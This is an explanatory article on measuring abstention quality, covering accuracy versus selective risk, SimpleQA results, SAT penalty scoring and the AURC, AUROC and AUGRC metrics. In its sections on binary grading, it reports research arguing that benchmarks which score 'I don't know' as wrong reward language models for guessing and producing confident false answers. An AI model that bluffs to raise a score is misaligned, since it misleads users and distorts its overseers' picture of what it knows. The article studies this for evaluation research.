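# Measuring abstention quality and the accuracy-coverage tradeoff

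## What a model that can decline is measured on

An abstention is a response that declines to give an answer, such as "I don't know." Language models can abstain on any question, and older machine-learning systems that classify images or records can leave doubtful cases to a person. Besides giving wrong answers, a system that can decline may fail by withholding an answer that would have been right. The more readily it declines, the fewer wrong answers it gives, and usually the fewer right ones too. Researchers call this the accuracy-coverage or risk-coverage tradeoff. They have not agreed on a single score for how well a model handles it, and the same models rank differently depending on which score is used.

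### Three outcomes and four ratios

Most of these scores start from a count of how many questions a model answers correctly, answers wrongly and declines. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a widely used OpenAI test of 4,326 short factual questions that is built on this count. A language model compares each response with a reference answer and marks it "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". One example asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is a response that names Weghorst but adds, with some doubt, that van Dijk also scored. A response that tells the user to look it up on the internet counts as not attempted.

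Write R for the number of right answers, W for wrong ones, D for declined questions, and N = R + W + D for the total. Four ratios follow:

- coverage = (R + W) / N, the share of all questions that the model answers;
- accuracy = R / N, correct answers over all questions, with abstentions in the denominator;
- selective accuracy = R / (R + W), correct answers over answered questions;
- selective risk = W / (R + W), which is one minus selective accuracy.

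Names for these metrics vary between papers. Wei and colleagues, for example, call accuracy "overall correct" and selective accuracy "correct given attempted". Accuracy equals coverage times selective accuracy, so a model that declines more questions loses accuracy unless its selective accuracy rises enough to offset the lost coverage. That cannot happen if the model would have answered any of the newly declined questions correctly.

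### Models A, B and C

Three imaginary models take a test of 100 questions. Model A answers every question and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B answers 60, getting 50 right and 10 wrong, and declines the other 40. Model C declines every question.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Coverage | Accuracy | Selective accuracy | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
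| B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 60% | 50% | 83% | 17% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% | none | none |

A leads on accuracy, 60% to 50%, but B leads on selective accuracy, 83% to 60%. Accuracy measures how often a user gets a correct answer, while selective accuracy measures how often an answer is correct when the model gives one.

Model C has no selective accuracy, because the formula gives zero divided by zero. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) accordingly define selective risk only where coverage is above zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) are looser in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, where they remark that a system trivially gets zero risk by rejecting every input. On either convention, selective risk is nearly useless unless coverage is reported with it, since a model that answers only one easy question in a hundred can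 have zero selective risk.

The table also doesn't show how B would have answered the 40 questions it declined. If it would have got 10 of them right, its forced-answer accuracy, meaning its accuracy when told to answer every question, would be 60%, the same as A's. If it would have got none right, the figure would be 50%, and every abstention would have spared the user an error. If it would have got all 40 right, the figure would be 90%, and B would be much more knowledgeable than A but would have declined 40 questions it could answer correctly.

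Real models produce the same reversal as A and B. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and answered 26% wrongly. The older one, o4-mini, declined 1%, answered 24% correctly and answered 75% wrongly. The older model's accuracy is two points higher, but it gave 49 more wrong answers per hundred questions. Its selective accuracy, calculated from the same figures, is 24%, compared with 46% for the newer model.

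Both models do poorly here partly because SimpleQA's question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from earlier OpenAI models was wrong. All of these ratios, including coverage, depend on the question set and would change with an easier one.

### Confidence scores and calibration

Some systems attach a confidence score to each answer, which allows richer measurement. A confidence score is any number that ranks answers from most to least likely to be right. An image classifier usually computes a probability for every class it knows, and the highest can serve as the score. The system answers when the score reaches a cut-off and declines otherwise. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, note that a score between 0 and 1 makes the cut-off easier to choose but isn't required. Only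 the order of the scores determines which answers the system declines first. Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, describe the ideal score as one that orders cases by their loss, so that in a simple right-or-wrong test every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

A chatbot's reply doesn't include a confidence score, but a tester can obtain one. Wei and colleagues tried two methods. In the first, they asked the model for its best guess and its confidence as a percentage. In the second, they asked the model the same question 100 times and used the share of responses that gave the most common answer.

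Calibration is a stricter property than good ranking. A score is calibrated if it can be read as a probability:

P(answer is right | score = s) = s, for every value s that occurs.

Three quarters of the answers that a model gives with a stated confidence of 75% should be right. The models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2024 consistently stated a confidence that was far too high. The frequency of an answer across repeated samples was a better measure of confidence, and for o1-preview it roughly matched the answer's chance of being right.

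A model's confidence scores can be well calibrated without ranking its answers usefully, and the reverse is also possible. Halving every score of a well-calibrated model ruins the calibration but leaves the ranking unchanged. If Model A instead assigns 60% confidence to each of its 100 answers and gets 60 of them right, it is perfectly calibrated on this test, but its scores are useless for deciding what to decline because they are all the same.

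### The risk-coverage curve, and why a chatbot gives only a point

A tester who has a confidence score for each answer can work out how the model would have done at any level of caution. The tester collects an answer to every question, sorts the answers from most to least confident, and moves a cut-off down the list. When the cut-off keeps the top k of N answers, coverage is k/N and selective risk is the share of those k that are wrong. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every k gives the risk-coverage curve.

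Suppose Model A has a fairly good score that ranks most of its 40 errors near the bottom of the list. The columns on the right show the same model with a perfect ranking and with a random one.

| Coverage | Wrong answers so far | Selective risk | With perfect ranking | With random ranking (on average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 5% | 0% | 40% |
| 40% | 4 | 10% | 0% | 40% |
| 60% | 10 | 17% | 0% | 40% |
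| 80% | 22 | 27.5% | 25% | 40% |
| 100% | 40 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

All three versions have the same accuracy at full coverage, where A answers every question regardless of ranking, but they differ a great deal at lower coverage. At 60% coverage, the fairly good score gives A 50 right answers and 10 wrong ones, exactly Model B's result. In that case, A and B are equally good at separating the questions they get right from those they get wrong, and B simply declines more of them. With a random ranking, A would have about 24 wrong answers at that coverage, and B would be clearly better. With a perfect ranking, A would have no wrong answers.

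The two rows for A and B in the earlier table don't show which of these is true. A has more coverage and B has less risk, so comparing them depends on a part of A's curve that nobody has measured.

*OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters* (Geist and Wilkinson, 1992) describes how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology scored systems for optical character recognition (OCR), the automatic reading of text. The digit test had 58,646 handwritten numerals. Some entrants submitted files of zeros and ones that marked each reading as accepted or rejected, and each file gave one point on a plot of error rate against rejection rate. Most submitted a confidence between 0 and 1 for every numeral, and one such file gave the whole curve, which is the risk-coverage curve with the horizontal axis reversed.

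Geist also took part of the test himself. He read the first 10,000 numerals and typed a question mark for the 1.22% he found ambiguous. His error rate was 1.57% with the question marks scored as errors and 0.35% with them excluded. He could supply only these two points on the curve because he had not ranked his accepted readings by confidence. According to the paper, people probably cannot assign such confidences comfortably.

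Likewise, a chatbot that declines in words shows which questions it answered, but not which answers were the least reliable. Testing it gives a single point, such as Model B's 60% coverage and 17% risk. A tester who wants more information has to elicit a confidence score, change the instructions, or do something similar. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) changed the instructions for four leading models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, and the models declined more often as the prompt required more certainty. The point therefore describes a model under a particular prompt, and a published coverage figure may not hold for the same model under a different one.

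A weakness of curves is that they mix two abilities, answering well and ranking answers by how likely they are to be correct. In the 1992 test, one entrant's rejections looked unusually efficient. Geist and Wilkinson found that 90% of the readings it rejected were deliberately wrong, because the entrant had submitted an illegal character for numerals it meant to reject anyway. Rejecting them removed errors at an excellent rate, but submitting them had worsened the error rate at full coverage. A curve that improves steeply as the model declines more may show that the model is good at identifying its errors, or only that it makes many errors that are easy to spot.

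### From the reject option to rival scores

El-Yaniv and Wiener trace the idea of letting a machine decline to two papers by Chow, from 1957 and 1970, on automatic character and pattern recognition. Chow gave the recogniser a "reject option" and worked out the best rule for using it when the relevant probabilities are fully known, by weighing the penalty for an error against the penalty for a rejection. In his 1970 paper, he treated the choice of rule as a tradeoff between the error rate and the reject rate.

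The present vocabulary comes largely from El-Yaniv and Wiener, who adopted the name "selective classification" and put the "risk-coverage trade-off" at the centre of the subject. They describe a system as a pair (f, g), where f gives the answer for a case x and g(x) is the probability of accepting that answer. Coverage is the average of g over the whole population of cases, and risk is the average loss on the accepted ones:

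coverage = E[g(X)], risk = E[loss · g(X)] / E[g(X)].

With a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the ratios from the start of this discussion estimate these quantities on a finite test. The 2010 paper mainly examines which combinations of risk and coverage are achievable. Its cleanest result concerns a learner that must never err and has at least one perfectly correct rule among its candidates. The best such learner answers only where every candidate rule that fits its training examples gives the same answer. With finitely many candidates, the share of cases it has to decline shrinks towards zero as the examples accumulate, but with infinitely many, guaranteeing zero errors can force it to decline everything, like Model C.

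Later work set different goals for systems measured on both coverage and selective risk. Franc and colleagues compared three: the lowest total loss when each abstention carries a penalty, the highest coverage under a cap on selective risk, and the lowest selective risk at a required coverage. They proved that, when the probabilities are known, a system can meet all three by giving the best available answer if its expected loss is below some cut-off and declining if it is above. The scoring methods used for language models therefore differ less in how an ideal model ranks its answers than in where the cut-off belongs and who should set it. Plain accuracy encourages a model to guess every time, because declining scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. The area under the risk-coverage curve averages over all levels of coverage, so no cut-off has to be chosen. Other scores fix a tolerable error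 rate and report the coverage a model reaches within it, apply a set penalty to every wrong answer, or vary that penalty and state it in the prompt so that the model can adjust. Checking each abstention against a label differs from these methods because it judges the declined questions one at a time, and somebody must first decide which of them the model was right to decline.

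## Counting a declined question as a wrong one

Under plain accuracy, a model that admits it doesn't know the answer scores zero, the same as a model that invents a wrong one. Examiners have also had to decide whether to score students this way. The College Board, which runs the SAT, an American university admissions test, took points off for wrong answers until 2016. Its reasons for the change only partly apply to language models.

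### Why both might deserve zero

A tester who takes points off for wrong answers has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and the right penalty varies from question to question. Kalai and colleagues, who criticise the use of plain accuracy, point out that a chatbot does less harm by inventing the meaning of an acronym than by inventing the capacity limit of an elevator. They also cite OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour, which only ranks the outcomes, with a right answer best, no answer next and a wrong answer worst.

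Many penalties fit that ranking, and the choice among them can change which model scores higher. In the earlier example, Model A had 60 right and 40 wrong, and Model B had 50 right and 10 wrong. If the penalty for each wrong answer is a fifth of a point, A scores 52 and B scores 48. If it is a full point, A scores 20 and B scores 40. Accuracy sets the penalty at zero, which is also a choice, but testers can all use it without first agreeing on how bad an error is.

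Accuracy is also close to what a user cares about when errors are easy to catch. A programmer who runs tests on every proposed fix gains a lot from a good one but loses little from a bad one. If the model declines, the programmer has to look elsewhere. This argument is much weaker for a question about a drug dose, where the user may act on a wrong answer without ever finding out.

Finally, whoever deploys the model can decide after the test when it should decline. If the tester collects an answer and a confidence score for every question, the deployer can choose a confidence cut-off that suits the use, below which the model declines. On this view, the benchmark itself should measure knowledge.

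### What examiners learned about penalties

Students can score by luck on multiple-choice exams, and grading by accuracy makes this problem worse. A student who guesses blindly on 40 questions with five options each will get eight right on average, and two equally ignorant students can easily end up four or five points apart. According to *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests*, wrong answers are penalized because guessing adds random error to the scores and makes them less reliable.

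The usual remedy is formula scoring. With k options per question, R right answers and W wrong ones,

score = R − W/(k − 1).

With five options, a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point. A blind guess then has a one-in-five chance of gaining a point and a four-in-five chance of losing a quarter, so it gains nothing on average. The old SAT used this rule, deducting a quarter point for each wrong answer and nothing for a blank, according to the Texas Tribune's *College Board Announces Major SAT Changes* (2014).

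The formula removes the average gain from blind guessing but not the luck, so it makes scores more reliable only if it leads students to leave questions blank. *To Guess or Not to Guess* (Budescu and Bar-Hillel, 1993) examines whether leaving blanks makes sense for the student, and notes that examiners typically combine such formulas with instructions that discourage guessing. Yet a student who wants the highest expected score never does better by omitting a question, because a blind guess has the same expected score as a blank and any partial knowledge gives answering a higher one.

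Suppose two students can each narrow 30 five-option questions down to three options. Each guess has a one in three chance of being right, so under the formula it is worth 1/3 − (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/6 of a point on average. A student who guesses on all 30 gains about five points, while one who follows the instructions and leaves them blank gains none, although both know the same things. The penalised score therefore partly measures willingness to take risks. The essay *Shut Up And Guess* has an anecdote about a student who refused to guess on principle when wrong answers were penalised, but guessed freely on a later exam that had no penalty.

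Budescu and Bar-Hillel endorse "number-right" scoring, the examiners' name for plain accuracy. It discourages students from skipping questions, and it works better than penalised scoring when students have different motives or judge their own uncertainty poorly. Their decision-theory argument explains why temperament should affect a penalised score, but not how large the effect is in a real exam.

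The College Board gave a similar reason for its own change in *Test Specifications for the Redesigned SAT* (2015), saying that dropping the correction would remove test-taking strategies unrelated to the achievement being measured and encourage students to give their best answer to every question. The same redesign cut the answer options from five to four. Students first took the new test in March 2016, according to the College Board's *SAT Suite of Assessments Technical Manual* (2017).

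The decision is weaker evidence than it may seem. The Brown Daily Herald's *SAT to introduce new sections, remove penalties* (2014) reports that the revisions were partly driven by competition from the ACT, which had never penalised guessing. Examiners also haven't converged on one rule. The 2025 preprint of the paper by Kalai and colleagues lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and the AMC mathematics contests in the United States among the tests that penalise errors or once did.

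Formula scoring also has a different purpose from penalties for chatbot errors. It bases the penalty on the odds of a lucky guess, so the penalty shrinks as the number of possible answers grows. An open question such as "In what year did this person die?" has many possible answers, so the formula gives almost the same result as plain accuracy. People who want to penalise a chatbot's errors mostly worry about the harm a false answer does to someone who believes it. The College Board never had to weigh that harm, because a wrong answer on the SAT misleads nobody.

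The other difference is that students know the rule. The technical manual lists "No Penalty for Guessing" among the redesigned test's key features. This matters because number-right scoring disadvantages a student who omits questions out of caution more than formula scoring does. In the example above, the cautious student would fall about ten points behind instead of five, since each guess is now worth a third of a point. The rule keeps temperament from affecting scores only because it makes the best strategy obvious and everyone follows it.

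### Under binary grading, declining never pays

Kalai and colleagues give a short proof, which they call Observation 1, that binary grading creates an incentive to guess. Each question has a finite set of plausible responses, some of which are abstentions. A binary grader gives 1 to at least one response and 0 to the others, including every abstention. The paper represents the model's uncertainty about which responses would score 1 as a probability distribution over possible binary graders. The expected score of a response is then the probability, under that distribution, that the response is right.

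Whatever the beliefs, some response is right, so the probabilities must add up to at least one:

Σ P(response r is right) ≥ P(some response is right) = 1.

When a declined question counts as wrong, an abstention always scores zero. At least one actual answer has a probability above zero of being right, so it has a higher expected score than abstaining. If there are n possible answers, the most likely one has at least a 1/n chance of being right. For example, a model that has no idea of someone's birthday can still name a date and be right about once in 365 tries.

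The preprint calls the proof trivial, and the result depends mostly on its assumptions. It doesn't cover questions with no right answer, where a guess and an abstention both score zero, or tests whose answer key treats "cannot be determined" as the right answer. Above all, it shows how a model should respond to maximize its expected score when it has information about the grading, but not whether real models behave that way.

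Kalai and colleagues argue that counting a declined question as wrong affects real models because developers use benchmark scores to choose among data, training methods and finished models. If accuracy is the main score, developers will tend to keep changes that make a model guess more and drop changes that make it decline more. The researchers did not observe developers making these choices.

It does, however, measure what a developer would lose by adding abstention afterwards, as the defenders of accuracy recommend. In February 2026, the team ran four leading models on SimpleQA without mentioning a scoring rule. They then added a check in which each model answered a question twice, independently, and judged whether its two answers were consistent. The model kept its first answer if they were and declined otherwise. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the scores the paper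 reports.

| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones from every model. GPT-5, for example, lost 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per hundred questions. Accuracy still fell for all four models, because the check withheld some right answers and could not add any. A developer can add abstention after the test, but one who then reports accuracy will appear to have made the model worse.

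### How ten popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks in mid-2025 to find out how common this kind of grading is. Eight came from two leaderboards that combine existing tests, Stanford's HELM Capabilities and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, have their own leaderboards.

| Benchmark | Task | Grading | Credit for "I don't know" |
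|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level questions | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions in many subjects | Multiple choice | None |
| IFEval | Following detailed writing instructions | Check on each instruction | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad-level mathematics | Match with a reference answer | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real users' chats | Ten-point scale | Partial |
| BBH | 23 difficult tasks from a larger collection | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
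| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Match with a reference answer | None |
| MuSR | Multistep reasoning | Multiple choice | None |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 software problems from GitHub | Tests run on the proposed fix | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 expert-level questions | Multiple choice or match with a reference answer | None |

Even WildBench, the one exception, may favour guessing. Under its instructions, the grader, a language model, gives a 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and "I don't know" would probably get that score. A "fair" response that contains factual errors or hallucinations can get a 5 or 6.

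Language models also do some of the grading in Omni-MATH, MATH and Humanity's Last Exam, and such graders sometimes accept a long answer that is wrong. A model that guesses instead of declining can therefore get credit even when its guess is wrong.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues argue that this does not replace giving credit for declining. A model that gives the user only false answers, each with 0% stated confidence, has a calibration error of zero.

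The review covers a small, prominent sample. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of tests, and a fraction of them allow "I don't know". One is BBQ, a test of social bias. One of its questions describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing a bombing and asks who likely planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell.

The count also groups very different tests together. Giving no credit for declining is a serious problem in a test such as GPQA, whose graduate-level questions a model may well be unable to answer. It matters much less in IFEval, where the task is to write a summary of a certain length without commas and a model has little reason to say that it doesn't know. The review establishes that the best-known scoreboards almost never reward declining, but not how far their rankings would change if they did.

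### The same two models, told and not told to guess

Kalai and colleagues also tested directly whether accuracy ranks models by knowledge. They gave the SimpleQA questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini, once as written and once with a note that guessing carried no penalty and that the model should make its best guess.

| Model | Condition | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
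| GPT-5-mini | Asked normally | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Asked normally | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini is 4.6 points more accurate than GPT-5-mini when both are asked normally, but GPT-5-mini is 1.6 points more accurate when both are told to guess. Both differences are statistically significant (P < 0.01). The models were the same in both conditions. The ranking reversed because GPT-5-mini had been declining questions that it could sometimes get right, while o4-mini had already been guessing, so the instruction hardly changed its results.

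The second condition indicates how GPT-5-mini would have done on the questions it declined, which is the information that was missing for the imaginary Model B. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions per hundred. Its right answers rose by 5.8 per hundred and its wrong answers by 55.9. If its other answers stayed much the same, it got roughly one in eleven of the extra questions right. Even at that low rate, the additional right answers were enough to reverse the ranking.

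OpenAI's 2025 post on hallucination gives different figures for what looks like the same comparison. In the post, the newer model, called gpt-5-thinking-mini, gets 22% right and o4-mini gets 24%. Those figures come from the GPT-5 system card, the technical report OpenAI published with the model. Kalai and colleagues ran the models again through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, with its default settings.

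The two sets are easy to confuse because the post's 22% is almost identical to the 21.8% that GPT-5-mini scored when told to guess. But the model in the post declined more than half of the questions, while the model told to guess declined almost none. Mixing the sets can also reverse the result. Comparing GPT-5-mini's 21.8% from the later paper with o4-mini's 24% from the post would make the older model seem more accurate. Even o4-mini's ordinary accuracy differs by more than three points between the two sources, about twice the gap between the models when both are told to guess.

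Accuracy therefore measures knowledge only if every model has been told that a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank. The College Board tells students this. If a benchmark doesn't explain its scoring, its accuracy figures mix what a model knows with how readily it guesses, the same problem that examiners found with penalties for wrong answers. A tester who wants to measure knowledge can easily fix this by stating the scoring rule in the prompt, and can keep plain accuracy as the score.

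The repaired score still doesn't reflect how often each model gives wrong answers when asked normally, which users would notice. When told to guess, the two models give wrong answers at nearly the same rate, 76.7% and 79.3%. When asked normally, o4-mini gives more than three and a half times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering, so the normal condition is closer to everyday use. In that condition, GPT-5-mini avoids more than half of the errors it would make if told to guess, but accuracy doesn't measure this reduction.

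## Summarising the whole risk-coverage curve in one number

Letting the deployer choose a confidence cut-off after the test, as defenders of accuracy recommend, only helps if the model's confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Accuracy doesn't measure this separation, and Model A's accuracy was 60% whether its confidence ranking was perfect or random. The risk-coverage curve shows the difference, but researchers comparing a dozen confidence scores on several datasets want one number for each, and they usually use some kind of area under the curve.

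### Why average over every cut-off

A tester rarely knows how much error users will tolerate. A clinic might act only on the 10% of answers with the highest confidence scores, while a trivia app might show nearly every answer, so selective risk at 70% coverage describes neither use. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that a fixed cut-off suits the evaluation of a single application, but that comparing methods in general requires a score that covers all cut-offs.

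Franc and colleagues interpret the area under the risk-coverage curve as the expected selective risk when the target coverage is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. This even spread represents the tester's uncertainty about what coverage a user will want.

That assumption gives a user who keeps 5% of the answers as much weight as one who keeps 95%, although few people would deploy a chatbot that declines 95% of questions. A good average also doesn't guarantee a good result at the coverage a user needs. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses such an area to compare classifiers, and describes a policy that gets a favourable area because it does best at coverages of 50% to 70%, but does worse than its rivals at 80%.

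### AURC and excess AURC

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, because researchers had no agreed way to judge confidence scores. If R_k is the selective risk when the model keeps only the k most confident of its N answers, then

AURC = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N) / N.

A lower AURC is better. A random ranking has the same expected selective risk at every coverage, so its expected AURC equals the overall error rate, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out.

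AURC therefore depends on accuracy as well as on ranking. To compare results across different problems, Geifman and colleagues subtract the AURC that a perfect ranking of the same answers would have. If r is the overall error rate, a perfect ranking has no errors until coverage reaches 1 − r. Beyond that point every additional answer is wrong, and the selective risk at coverage c is (c − (1 − r))/c. Integrating from 1 − r to 1 gives

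AURC of the perfect ranking ≈ r + (1 − r) · ln(1 − r),

and the excess AURC is the AURC minus this amount. Their example is a classifier for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. It is wrong on about 29% of 10,000 test images at full coverage and on about 6% at half coverage. A perfect ranking of the same predictions would still have an AURC of 0.048, because no ranking can remove the errors at full coverage.

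The subtraction doesn't affect comparisons between confidence scores for the same answers, because it lowers each score's AURC by the same amount. When models differ in accuracy, it doesn't fully remove the effect of that difference. At error rate r, the expected excess AURC of a random ranking is −(1 − r) · ln(1 − r), which is 0.09 when 10% of the answers are wrong and 0.31 when 40% are. The less accurate model's excess AURC is therefore more than three times as high, even though both rankings are random. Traub and colleagues cite two earlier papers that also found excess AURC to be sensitive to accuracy.

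### AUROC, and two models it cannot tell apart

AUROC isolates ranking quality more cleanly. The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which here plots the share of right answers kept against the share of wrong answers kept as the cut-off moves. There is a simpler equivalent definition, which Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, use for language models:

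AUROC = P(a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one).

If we pair every right answer on a test with every wrong one, AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence score, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. AUROC doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that is right 5% of the time can have an AUROC of 1.

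Two imaginary models, X and Y, each answer ten questions and get two wrong. X's errors are its most confident and least confident answers. Y's errors rank fifth and sixth in confidence.

| Answers kept | Wrong in X | Selective risk of X | Wrong in Y | Selective risk of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 1 | 20% |
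| 6 | 1 | 17% | 2 | 33% |
| 7 | 1 | 14% | 2 | 29% |
| 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | 1 | 11% | 2 | 22% |
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 2 | 20% |

Each model has 8 × 2 = 16 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. X's top error outranks all eight right answers and its bottom error outranks none, so 8 of the 16 pairs are in the correct order. Each of Y's errors has four right answers above it, so 8 of its 16 pairs are also in the correct order. Both models therefore have an AUROC of 8/16 = 0.50, no better than chance.

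Averaging the selective risks gives very different results. X has an AURC of 0.303 and Y has 0.149. A random ranking would average 0.2, so X is much worse than chance by AURC and Y is better. Subtracting the perfect ranking's 0.031 leaves an excess AURC of 0.272 for X and 0.118 for Y.

Which model is better depends on how much error the user will accept. If selective risk must stay within 15%, X can answer 90% of the questions and Y only 40%. If it must stay within 5%, Y can still answer 40% and X cannot answer any. Because the two curves cross, ranking the models with a single number requires choosing which coverages count most. If one curve lay below the other throughout, the model with the lower AURC would be the better choice for every user.

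### Why AURC punishes confident errors

The large gap between X and Y comes almost entirely from X's first answer. An error at rank k enters every average from R_k onward. It makes up 1/k of the first of them, 1/(k + 1) of the next, and so on down to 1/N, so its total contribution to AURC is

(1/N) · (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/N).

In a list of ten, an error adds 0.293 at rank 1, 0.085 at rank 5, 0.065 at rank 6 and 0.010 at rank 10, so X's first error adds 29 times as much as its last.

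Traub and colleagues consider this excessive and attribute it to the denominator of selective risk, which counts only accepted answers. They replace selective risk with generalised risk, the number of accepted wrong answers divided by all N questions. This equals coverage times selective risk, and is the chance that a question leads to a wrong answer that reaches the user. Its average over all cut-offs is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). An error at rank k adds 1/N to the generalised risk at each of the N − k + 1 cut-offs that accept it, so it adds (N − k + 1)/N² to the AUGRC. In a list of ten, errors at ranks 1, 5, 6 and 10 add 0.10, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.01. X and Y both have an AUGRC of 0.11.

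AUGRC can also be written in terms of accuracy (acc) and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)².

We can derive the two terms by counting. Each error contributes one unit for itself and one for every answer ranked below it, and AUGRC is the total divided by N². When a right answer is ranked below an error, the pair is in the wrong order. With R right and W wrong answers, there are (1 − AUROC) · R · W such pairs, and dividing by N² gives the first term, the part of AUGRC due to poor ranking. Pairs in which both answers are wrong give the second term, the part due to making errors at all. No ranking can reduce the second term, because the user receives every error at full coverage.

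For X and Y, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 + ½ × 0.04 = 0.10, while the direct sum gives 0.11. The direct sum includes one unit for each pair of wrong answers and one for each error itself, which makes W(W + 1)/2 units, but the formula's second term includes only W²/2. The formula therefore omits half a unit per error. This difference equals (1 − acc)/(2N), which is 0.01 here and shrinks toward zero as the test grows.

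By Traub and colleagues' formula, AUGRC is half the probability that, of two answers drawn at random, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. They interpret AUGRC as the whole probability. But if every answer is wrong, that probability is 1, while AUGRC is ½, its maximum.

The formula also implies that AUGRC adds information beyond AUROC only when accuracy differs. When two confidence scores are applied to the same set of answers, accuracy is fixed, so AUGRC ranks them exactly as AUROC does. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) confirms the formula to within 0.00001 on its own data and therefore does not treat AUGRC as an independent check.

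### Whether confident errors deserve the weight

Traub and colleagues mainly object that a model can improve in both accuracy and AUROC and still get a worse AURC. For example, suppose a third model, Z, gets three of ten answers wrong, at ranks 4, 5 and 6. Its accuracy (70%) and AUROC (0.43) are both lower than X's, but its AURC is better, at 0.259 compared with X's 0.303. Its AUGRC is worse, at 0.18 compared with X's 0.11.

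In a real case on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, a classifier trained with a method called DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and a higher AUROC than one that used Monte Carlo dropout, but a worse AURC. A few very confident errors caused the worse AURC, and the misclassified images turned out to be ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

The DeepGamblers classifier made 446 errors on the 10,000 test images. If those errors were ranked perfectly, its AURC would be about 0.00101. A single error on the most confident image would add 0.00098, nearly doubling it. The effect of one bad label at the top of the ranking can therefore be larger than the differences the test is meant to detect.

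The team compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, including house numbers, tissue slides and wildlife photographs, to learn how often the choice of area matters. They ranked the scores by AURC and by AUGRC on 500 resamples of each test set, then averaged the ranks. The top three differed between the two metrics on five of the six datasets. Statistical tests indicated that the rankings were stable under each metric, so chance variation in the test images is unlikely to explain the differences. The main comparison also tuned some methods separately for each metric, but many reversals remain in a supplementary table that uses the same settings for both.

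This shows that the choice matters in practice, but not that AUGRC is better. The team also lists five requirements for a good summary score and finds that only AUGRC meets them all. One requires ranking quality to depend on how many swaps separate a ranking from the perfect one. AURC, unlike AUROC, doesn't work that way, so accepting this requirement already rules out AURC.

There is a reasonable case for rejecting it. People are most likely to act without checking on the answers a model is surest of, and no practical cut-off removes an error at the top of the list. A user who keeps X's two most confident answers gets one wrong answer out of two. Such errors have little effect on AUGRC, because the generalised risk can never exceed the coverage. X's generalised risk is 10% when it keeps only its top answer, which is wrong, and 20% when it keeps all ten answers, two of which are wrong. The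 first result counts as better even though every answer kept was wrong.

AURC averages the error rate among the answers a user relies on, while AUGRC averages the number of errors per question asked. AURC seems closer to what a cautious user wants to know, since that user has chosen low coverage in order to trust the remaining answers. But the objection about bad labels still holds, and question sets for language models contain wrong reference answers too. A tester should at least read through the most confident errors before reporting AURC.

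### Estimating the area from a limited test

A test set is a sample, and the AURC calculated from it is an estimate of the value for the whole population of questions. Zhou and colleagues derive that population value as a weighted average of the losses:

AURC = E[α · loss], with α = −ln(1 − G),

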